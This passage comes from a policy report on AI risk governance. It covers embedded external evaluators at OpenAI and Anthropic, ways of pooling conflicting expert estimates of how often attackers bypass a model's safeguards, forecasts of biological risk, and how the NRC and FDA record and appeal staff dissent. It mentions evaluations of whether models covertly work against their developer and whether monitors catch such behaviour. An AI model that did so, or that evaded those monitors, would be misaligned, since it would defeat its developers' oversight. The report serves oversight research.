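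In 2020 the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

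Delegation was only one of the causes. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so government reviewers are not necessarily independent either. Congress kept the delegation system, which gives the FAA the help of engineers who know the aircraft well, but passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects for this work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no comparable tie to an outside authority.

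### What distant reviewers miss

The argument against separating reviewers completely from product teams is that they would know too little about the system. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, the company clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to build their own model of the system.

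Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research organization SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, also from the outside, using 65 weighted criteria that included how each company governs risk. Readers can use such grades to compare what companies have promised, but not to learn whether a committee has ever refused a release that the chief executive wanted.

Reviewers outside the company also tend to start late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the final version also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo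 has an interest in this argument because it wants to evaluate models from inside companies, but the timing of the break-in supports its claim.

One solution is to have reviewers work inside the company but be employed by someone else. Anthropic has compared this to the way regulators already station examiners in the largest banks. Such reviewers may come to think like the company's staff. David Beim, a finance professor who examined the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks in 2009, found its staff too deferential to the banks. One person told Beim of seeing this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Moving reviewers between companies every year or two would reduce the problem, though each new reviewer would need time to learn how the company works.

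### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company announced pilot assessments by four organizations.

| Organization | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
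| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the access fell short of Altman's promise. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI may provide unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but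 OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

Access to staff is a particular weakness. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm information.

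These rules could prevent rumors from becoming published findings, but they could also discourage the employees with the most important information, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The pilots also address conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. Such periods usually make people wait before moving between a reviewing organization and the company it reviews, so the company cannot reward a lenient reviewer with an immediate job.

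A rule about jobs would not address every conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work. Goodfire's research may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that OpenAI might buy and that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers is a poor substitute for an auditor.

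If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. Assessors can therefore bypass the product teams, though the final decision is still made within OpenAI's governance.

The organizations are not completely free to publish. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI cannot do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Both Apollo and Transluce can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix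 problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until after a launch.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include a model awaiting a release decision. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings and has the authority to halt a release. Directors who receive a critical report therefore cannot claim ignorance, though the public may learn little before the decision.

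The first reported disagreement came within weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to firmly conclude whether OpenAI's models would work against their developer.

### Arrangements elsewhere

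Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It also encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

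Even these redactions can remove a great deal of evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, but they can rely on METR's judgment of it rather than Anthropic's.

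Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets a strict version of this standard. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses these companies' models for free. It still needs companies' permission for much of its work, so a company could respond to a harsh report by refusing the next assessment.

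That has not happened at Anthropic so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a staff survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later.

Google took part in a more limited exercise with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company provided its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public report that included non-public information only with the companies' approval. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than timed to product launches. This frees reviewers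 from launch deadlines, but a report may come too late to affect a particular release.

| | Who employs the reviewers | What they can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Reports from staff, plus further evidence it requests | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | What OpenAI agrees to provide | Transluce, except for redactions and internal-only models |
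| METR at Anthropic | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | METR, except for redactions |
| Outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case | Outside organizations | Mostly published documents | The reviewers |

Government institutes do not depend on AI companies for salaries or future business. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that the American and British institutes had worked with it on testing, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. But the UK AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. The EU's AI Office now has the legal power to demand documents and access, though its small staff limits how much it can examine.

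These outside bodies also have ties to one another. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also advises the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Working together lets them share scarce expertise, but if METR's methods fail to detect a danger, the UK and the EU may both miss it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even independent reviewers with good access may have little effect if their work carries little weight in companies' decisions. To avoid this, Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For Model M, one such claim would be that monitoring misses no more than half of the attackers who get past the filters. If the assessors found that it missed 80%, the company could not easily give a vague response. It would have to strengthen the monitoring,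 restrict the release or explain why it was going ahead even though reviewers had disproved the claim.

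## Combining the estimates of experts who disagree

Independent reviewers can reach very different estimates from the same test results. Suppose three of them estimate Model M's bypass share at 5%, 10% and 40% (all of Model M's numbers are illustrative) because they disagree about how closely the testers resemble real attackers. The company needs a single figure to compare with its limit of 0.5 in 1,000, and it can combine the estimates in several reasonable ways.

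| Pooling rule | Pooled bypass share | Added yearly risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 0.40 in 1,000 | Passes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 13.6% | 0.54 in 1,000 | Fails |
| Plain mean | 18.3% | 0.73 in 1,000 | Fails |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the choice of pooling rule determines whether the release goes ahead. A manager who sees the estimates before choosing a rule can pick the one that gives the answer they want. The company therefore has to commit to a rule before the reviewers submit their estimates.

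### What each rule assumes

The median does not depend on how extreme the highest estimate is. If the most pessimistic reviewer had said 90% instead of 40%, the pooled share would still be 10%. This protects the result from a carelessly made outlier, but it also discards the warning if that reviewer has noticed something the other two missed.

The geometric mean works with odds. An estimate *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the three estimates become 0.053, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.157, which converts back to 13.6%. One high estimate moves this result less than it moves the plain mean, but one very low estimate can dominate it. A single estimate of 0% would make the pooled share 0%, whatever the other reviewers said.

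When the limit is on expected risk, the plain mean is the best way to combine the estimates. The three reviewers' estimates imply added risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.6 in 1,000. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the expected added risk is their average, about 0.73 in 1,000. A company that prefers the median should explain why it gives so little weight to the highest estimate.

Reviewers usually give ranges as well as single numbers, and ranges are easy to combine badly. Suppose one reviewer thinks the bypass share is between 3% and 8%, and another thinks it is between 30% and 50%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of 16.5% to 29%, which both reviewers would reject. A better method averages the probabilities that the reviewers assign to each possible value, so that both 5% and 40% remain plausible in the combined estimate.

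### Delphi and IDEA

Before pooling the estimates, the company can try to find out why its reviewers disagree. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. A junior engineer can then contradict a senior colleague without doing so in a meeting. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, counts this reduced social pressure as a major strength. But if the estimates converge, the organizer can't be sure whether the experts learned something or just moved toward the majority.

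The IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi, is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first make private estimates, then discuss their differences and make second private estimates, which the organizer combines mathematically. The discussion lets experts share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't have to agree. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Asking for all four helps to reduce overconfidence.

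For Model M, the reviewers might discover through discussion that the one who said 40% had included attackers who buy a jailbreak, while the others had counted only those who find their own. They would then have been answering different questions, and no pooling rule could have corrected for that.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on questions about natural resources. Pooled judgments almost always did better than individual ones, and the discussion round improved judgments further.

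### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA do not require the organizer to judge whose estimates deserve more trust. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who have done well on seed questions. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For Model M, a seed question might be how many hours outside testers needed to defeat an earlier model's safeguards.

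For each question, experts state three values. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score measures how closely an expert's results match those shares:

**T = 2N × Σ s<sub>k</sub> ln(s<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k</sub>)**

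**C = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least T**

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of true answers that fell in bin *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share expected there if the expert's ranges are accurate. If the two shares match in every bin, *T* is 0 and *C* is 1. A *C* close to 0 means an expert with accurate ranges would rarely do so badly by chance.

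An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

**I = average over the questions of Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln(p<sub>k</sub> / r<sub>k</sub>)**

In this formula, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the fraction of the question's whole range that bin *k* covers. The whole range includes every expert's values and the true answer, usually with an extra 10% at each end. An expert who spreads probability evenly across the whole range scores 0, and one who gives narrow ranges scores higher.

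An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, but is zero if *C* falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled panel the best combined score on the seed questions. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that calibration varies much more between experts than information does, so calibration largely determines the weights. Information mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

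Suppose Model M's three reviewers answer ten seed questions, and the cut-off is low enough to keep all of them:

| Reviewer's estimate of the bypass share | True answers in the four bins | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

**(0.6 × 5%) + (0.3 × 10%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 10%**

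The release adds 0.4 in 1,000 to the risk and passes. The most pessimistic reviewer gets little weight because four of the ten true answers fell outside that reviewer's 90% ranges, when only one should have.

This verdict depends on very little evidence. If two of those four answers had fallen inside the ranges, one on each side of the middle value, the same reviewer would have had almost half the total weight. The pooled share would be about 23% and the added risk 0.91 in 1,000. A cut-off above 0.10 would exclude this reviewer and reduce the added risk to 0.27 in 1,000. Cooke says that experts with zero weight are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures their input. That would not be true for Model M, because neither of the other reviewers thinks the bypass share could be near 40%.

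### Does weighting by performance work?

The main evidence comes from *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which analyzed 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015 on subjects including volcanoes, invasive fish and the effectiveness of surgery. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. In another article on these studies, Colson and Cooke reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them.

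Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in all but one study, but this comparison is too generous to performance weighting because it used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Such a test can't show whether the weights would help with new questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier tests of this kind for the same reason, and also because they judged Cooke's method by Cooke's own score.

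Colson and Cooke addressed the second problem with cross-validation. They calculated weights from 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the pooled estimates on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it scoring higher in at least 26 would be 0.001. Its combined score was typically about 1.4 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.4 times without cross-validation.

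That advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about three-quarters as high. This tradeoff may be good for someone planning a budget, but it is less attractive to someone deciding whether to release Model M, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the outcome the limit is meant to prevent.

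The result also depends on how the questions are split. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 19 of 33 studies, which could easily be chance. When 80% are used to set the weights, a study with ten seed questions has only two left for the test. Cooke also has an obvious interest in the method. However, one result from an earlier cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues does not rely on Cooke's score. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions.

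Another early test, by Robert Clemen, was less favorable to performance weighting. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the tester leaves out one tail, the expert who favors heads looks four times as credible, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how Clemen's test would have come out without the bias.

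A more recent criticism is that the calibration formula treats seed questions as independent, but analysts often choose related ones, such as the same indicator in several regions. One surprise can then make every answer look wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that the usual test could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

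Seed questions about AI safeguards would probably be related too, because one new jailbreak technique can affect many models at once. If Model M's ten questions were worth only six independent ones, the most pessimistic reviewer's calibration score would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. The pooled bypass share would be about 14%, and the release would add 0.57 in 1,000 and fail. Adding more similar questions would have limited benefit. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

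Equal weighting avoids these difficulties. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are uncertain. The validation studies justify performance weighting when there are enough relevant and reasonably independent seed questions. Without such questions, a company is probably safer using the plain mean.

### How the US nuclear regulator handles disagreement

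The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem with earthquakes. In the 1980s, two major studies used experts to estimate the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. According to *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, a 1997 report, disagreement among experts had led to disagreement about how much shaking a plant should be designed to withstand. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute sponsored the report to make such studies more stable. Its procedure is known as SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wrote the report.

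The procedure lets experts disagree. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* refers to the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means that the result should show the best estimate, the spread of opinion around it and the extremes that a competent specialist could defend.

SSHAC separates the people who argue for a theory from those who decide how much weight it deserves. Proponent experts defend particular models, and resource experts supply data. Studies range from Level 1 to Level 4, becoming more complex and expensive at each level. In the commonly used Level 3 version, a team of technical integrators evaluates the competing views and builds a probability distribution from them. The participants hold three workshops, on the available data, alternative models and feedback from preliminary results. A peer review panel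 examines the work at several stages, not only the final report.

For Model M, the integrators might give the 5% and 10% estimates a weight of 0.4 each and the 40% estimate a weight of 0.2. The average bypass share would then be 14%, and the release would add a risk of 0.56 in 1,000. The decision-maker would also learn that the integrators see a one-in-five chance of an added risk of 1.6 in 1,000, more than three times the limit. The average alone would not show this. The company would still need to say in advance whether its limit applies to the average or to a more cautious point in the distribution.

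The integrators base their weights on argument, whereas Cooke's method bases them on measured performance. Using argument suits questions with few known answers, but the result is only as good as the integrators' judgment. They could also dismiss a view as indefensible when it is merely unpopular. Seismic hazard changes slowly, but an AI company may replace its model within months, so a study of its safeguards could soon be out of date. A company could do one thorough study of attackers and routes to harm, then update only the parts that a new model changes.

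### Linking test scores to harm

Researchers have begun to use expert panels to link a model's test results to the damage it might cause. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour IDEA workshop on cyberattacks. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware without AI. They showed the experts five increasingly difficult tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

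The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But the two discussion groups had moved toward different answers. On the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the other group's were both 33%. The plain mean of these five estimates is 48%, which is not close to any of them.

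The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would benefit greatly from such a model. The second group thought that isolated puzzles provide little evidence about the messy work of a real attack. The reasons for this disagreement are more useful than the average estimate because they show which evidence would help. Another set of puzzles would not settle the question, but a trial measuring how much a model helps people with realistic work might.

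The study was a small pilot. Only seven experts estimated every task, with 15 minutes per task, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty encouraged them to keep raising their estimates.

Later that year, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to whole attacks. In their method, experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm. Building a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the kind of attack being modeled.

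To save time, the researchers also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. The averaged answers closely matched those of one of two human groups, and were similar when the researchers used a different benchmark. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five "experts" are the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

Panels of different language models can at least answer many seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though they were not best on every measure. The study does not show that weights based on questions with known answers would also work for forecasts of catastrophe.

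### Forecasts of biological risk

The most detailed forecasts concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

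The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about 89% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline, roughly what Model M's developer claims for its safeguards. But the experts judged the measures together, so a developer can't credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

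Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Pooling could not have corrected this mistake because most of the panel made it. Performance weights would have helped only if the few who expected faster progress had scored better on the seed questions.

A later study found a shared error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025.

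| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but made the worst predictions. A company that weighted its panel by qualifications would have got a less accurate combined estimate. But the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this one trial does not show that generalists are always better.

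The trial is the closest thing so far to a set of seed questions for AI and biological risk. The researchers scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. Among the 15 most accurate respondents, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. After the panel learned the trial's results, its median fell to 0.2% and the range of forecasts narrowed.

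### Questions with no known answers

Model M's developer could use results from tests of earlier models to write decent seed questions about the model's bypass share. Writing seed questions for its figure of 4.0 in 1,000 for an unprotected Model M would be much harder, because nobody has a record of predicting AI-enabled catastrophes. An expert who accurately forecasts how long a jailbreak takes may know little about how many people want to build a weapon. The developer should therefore use different panels, or at least different weights, for the two estimates.

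Asking more people does not solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a three-round Delphi study to survey 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk over five years. The panel estimated that, if current practices continued, 18 of them would each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

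That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth. A larger panel would narrow it even if every expert had the same blind spot. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Such results can help governments compare dangers, but they are too broad to determine whether Model M adds 0.4 or 0.6 in 1,000.

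### Experts with a stake in the answer

An expert may also have a reason to give a false estimate. Cooke's scoring discourages this on the seed questions, because experts score best in the long run by stating what they believe. But an employee who wants Model M released could answer those questions honestly, earn a high weight and then understate the bypass share. By the time anyone could check that estimate, the model would already be in use.

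Some pooling rules are easier to manipulate than others. Suppose two reviewers estimate 5% and 10%. A third reviewer can block Model M with any estimate above 22.5% if the estimates are combined by the plain mean, but can't block it if they are combined by the median. The median therefore protects the company from one biased pessimist, but it would also keep an honest reviewer who had found a serious flaw from blocking the model alone.

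Organizers can also reduce the influence of competing interests. Murray and Papadatos's workshop put people from the same organization in different groups. Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously and kept people with such interests out of the design and analysis, although some panelists may have worked for organizations with a commercial interest in AI. Anonymity makes it easier for employees to disagree with their managers, but it stops readers from checking whether people with a financial stake gave lower estimates. A company could let an outside organizer see the names and report any such pattern without identifying anyone.

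Whoever controls the panel can also change the result without altering any estimate. If Model M's developer later excluded the 40% estimate because it decided that the reviewer had misread the question, the mean would fall from 18.3% to 7.5%, and the release would pass at 0.30 in 1,000. The reviewer may have misread it, as two experts did in the malware workshop. The developer should therefore set the panel's membership, the exact question and the grounds for excluding an answer when it sets the pooling rule, and let a reviewer who misunderstood the question answer it again.

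## Recording and appealing dissent

A pooling rule gives a company one estimate, but the reviewers may still disagree. If Model M's developer takes the median of its three reviewers' estimates, it will use a bypass share of 10% and release the model. The reviewer who estimated 40% may still believe that the release adds 1.6 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, more than three times the limit (all of Model M's numbers are illustrative). The company can go ahead without addressing this objection, or it can record the dissent, which means keeping the written objection in the decision file and requiring whoever approves the release to answer it.

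Two US agencies have had formal procedures for recording and appealing dissent for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Staff at both agencies judge uncertain risks, as an AI company's safety committee does, and their managers can overrule them.

### Objecting before the NRC decides

Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, the responsible staff sign to show that they concur. Under the "non-concurrence" rules that the NRC (2020) adopted, an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document can refuse to concur and ask for a formal review, but a contractor can't. The employee must normally try to settle the matter informally first.

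1. The employee files a form, normally within five business days of announcing the objection. It gives the reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and any proposed alternatives.
2. The employee's supervisor reads the form, may add comments and may join the objection.
3. A senior manager, usually one level above the official who will sign the document, oversees the review. A coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee.
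4. If the employee wants a written answer, the coordinator records what the agency did about the objection and why.
5. The whole package goes back to everyone who has to sign. People who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.
6. The employee either concurs or continues to object. The NRC can issue the document in both cases, but not until it has completed these steps.

The fifth step matters most because it gives colleagues who signed without noticing a problem a chance to reconsider. But employees can avoid the procedure by asking the NRC to take their names off the document. Although the supervisor must then tell the other signatories about the disagreement, the official copy doesn't record it. If a reviewer of Model M could do the same, the decision file might look unanimous even though the reviewers disagreed.

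### Objecting after the NRC decides

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a Differing Professional Opinion. The rules issued by the NRC (2023) set a time goal for each stage:

| Stage | What happens | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A program manager checks that the issue is eligible and not a repeat without significant new information | 10 |
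| Informal settlement | The dissenter and the decision-maker may meet to look for a solution | 10 |
| Appointment of a panel | The NRC normally picks three specialists, one of them from the dissenter's own list if there is one | 10 |
| Panel report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | The head of the responsible office or region decides and explains why | 30 |

The total is 135 business days, or about six months. The dissenter then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners who head the agency. The agency aims to decide appeals within 77 business days, and the result is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

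Dissenters can't be anonymous, but a manager can submit a dissent for them and try to keep their names confidential. Dissenters can ask the NRC to publish the file after the case closes, though the official who decided the case also decides what to release. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years.

The panel's advice does not bind the decision-maker, who usually heads the office whose position is in dispute. This is a serious weakness. The rules partly compensate by barring the dissenter's immediate superiors from chairing the panel and, where possible, excluding people who helped form the disputed position. An office head who rejects the panel's advice must do so in writing.

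The NRC sped up both procedures in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports new targets of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence, which had typically taken 59, and 11 to 21 for a Differing Professional Opinion. The agency now ranks objections by safety importance and frees the assigned staff from other work. Two trial runs averaged 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, so they do not show that a panel can investigate a complex technical dispute in four weeks. Panels previously had 15 weeks just to write their reports.

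### The FDA's permanent file

An FDA employee can put an objection on record without appealing. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70 (as published by FindLaw), the file on every significant FDA decision must include the recommendations of the employees who handled it, significant differences of opinion, and how the agency resolved them. Anyone working on the matter may also add a signed memorandum. Nobody may alter or remove a finished document, and corrections must go into a new one. Memoranda outside the file have no official status, which gives managers a reason to put their own arguments in the file too.

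*Equal Voice* (2010, last revised August 2025), a policy of the FDA's drug center, distinguishes agreement from "alignment". Employees align with a decision if they will support it because the decision-maker considered all the views, even though they would have decided differently. Those who can't align may write a dispute statement and appeal to each higher level of management in turn, up to the center's director. Whoever decides the appeal should also sign the disputed decision, so that a senior manager who overrules a reviewer takes responsibility for the result.

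An appeal at the drug center can rely only on material the original decision-maker had a chance to review. New information, including a new analysis of old data, goes back to that person first. This prevents an appeal from becoming a second review with different evidence, but it can delay a dissenter who has just found a decisive flaw.

After the center's director has ruled in writing, employees can appeal through the agency-wide procedure that the FDA (2009) created for scientific disputes. A board chaired by the chief scientist examines whether the center followed its own process, heard the dissenter and considered all the relevant evidence. The FDA's commissioner then decides whether to send the case back. Neither the board nor the commissioner is responsible for reassessing whether the drug works.

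Work on the application continues during an appeal unless the center's director finds both that the dispute raises substantial questions about a significant public health risk and that waiting would not harm public health. Each center sets its own time limits. The director of the biologics center, for example, has 30 calendar days to address a dispute, according to the FDA.

### Earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon

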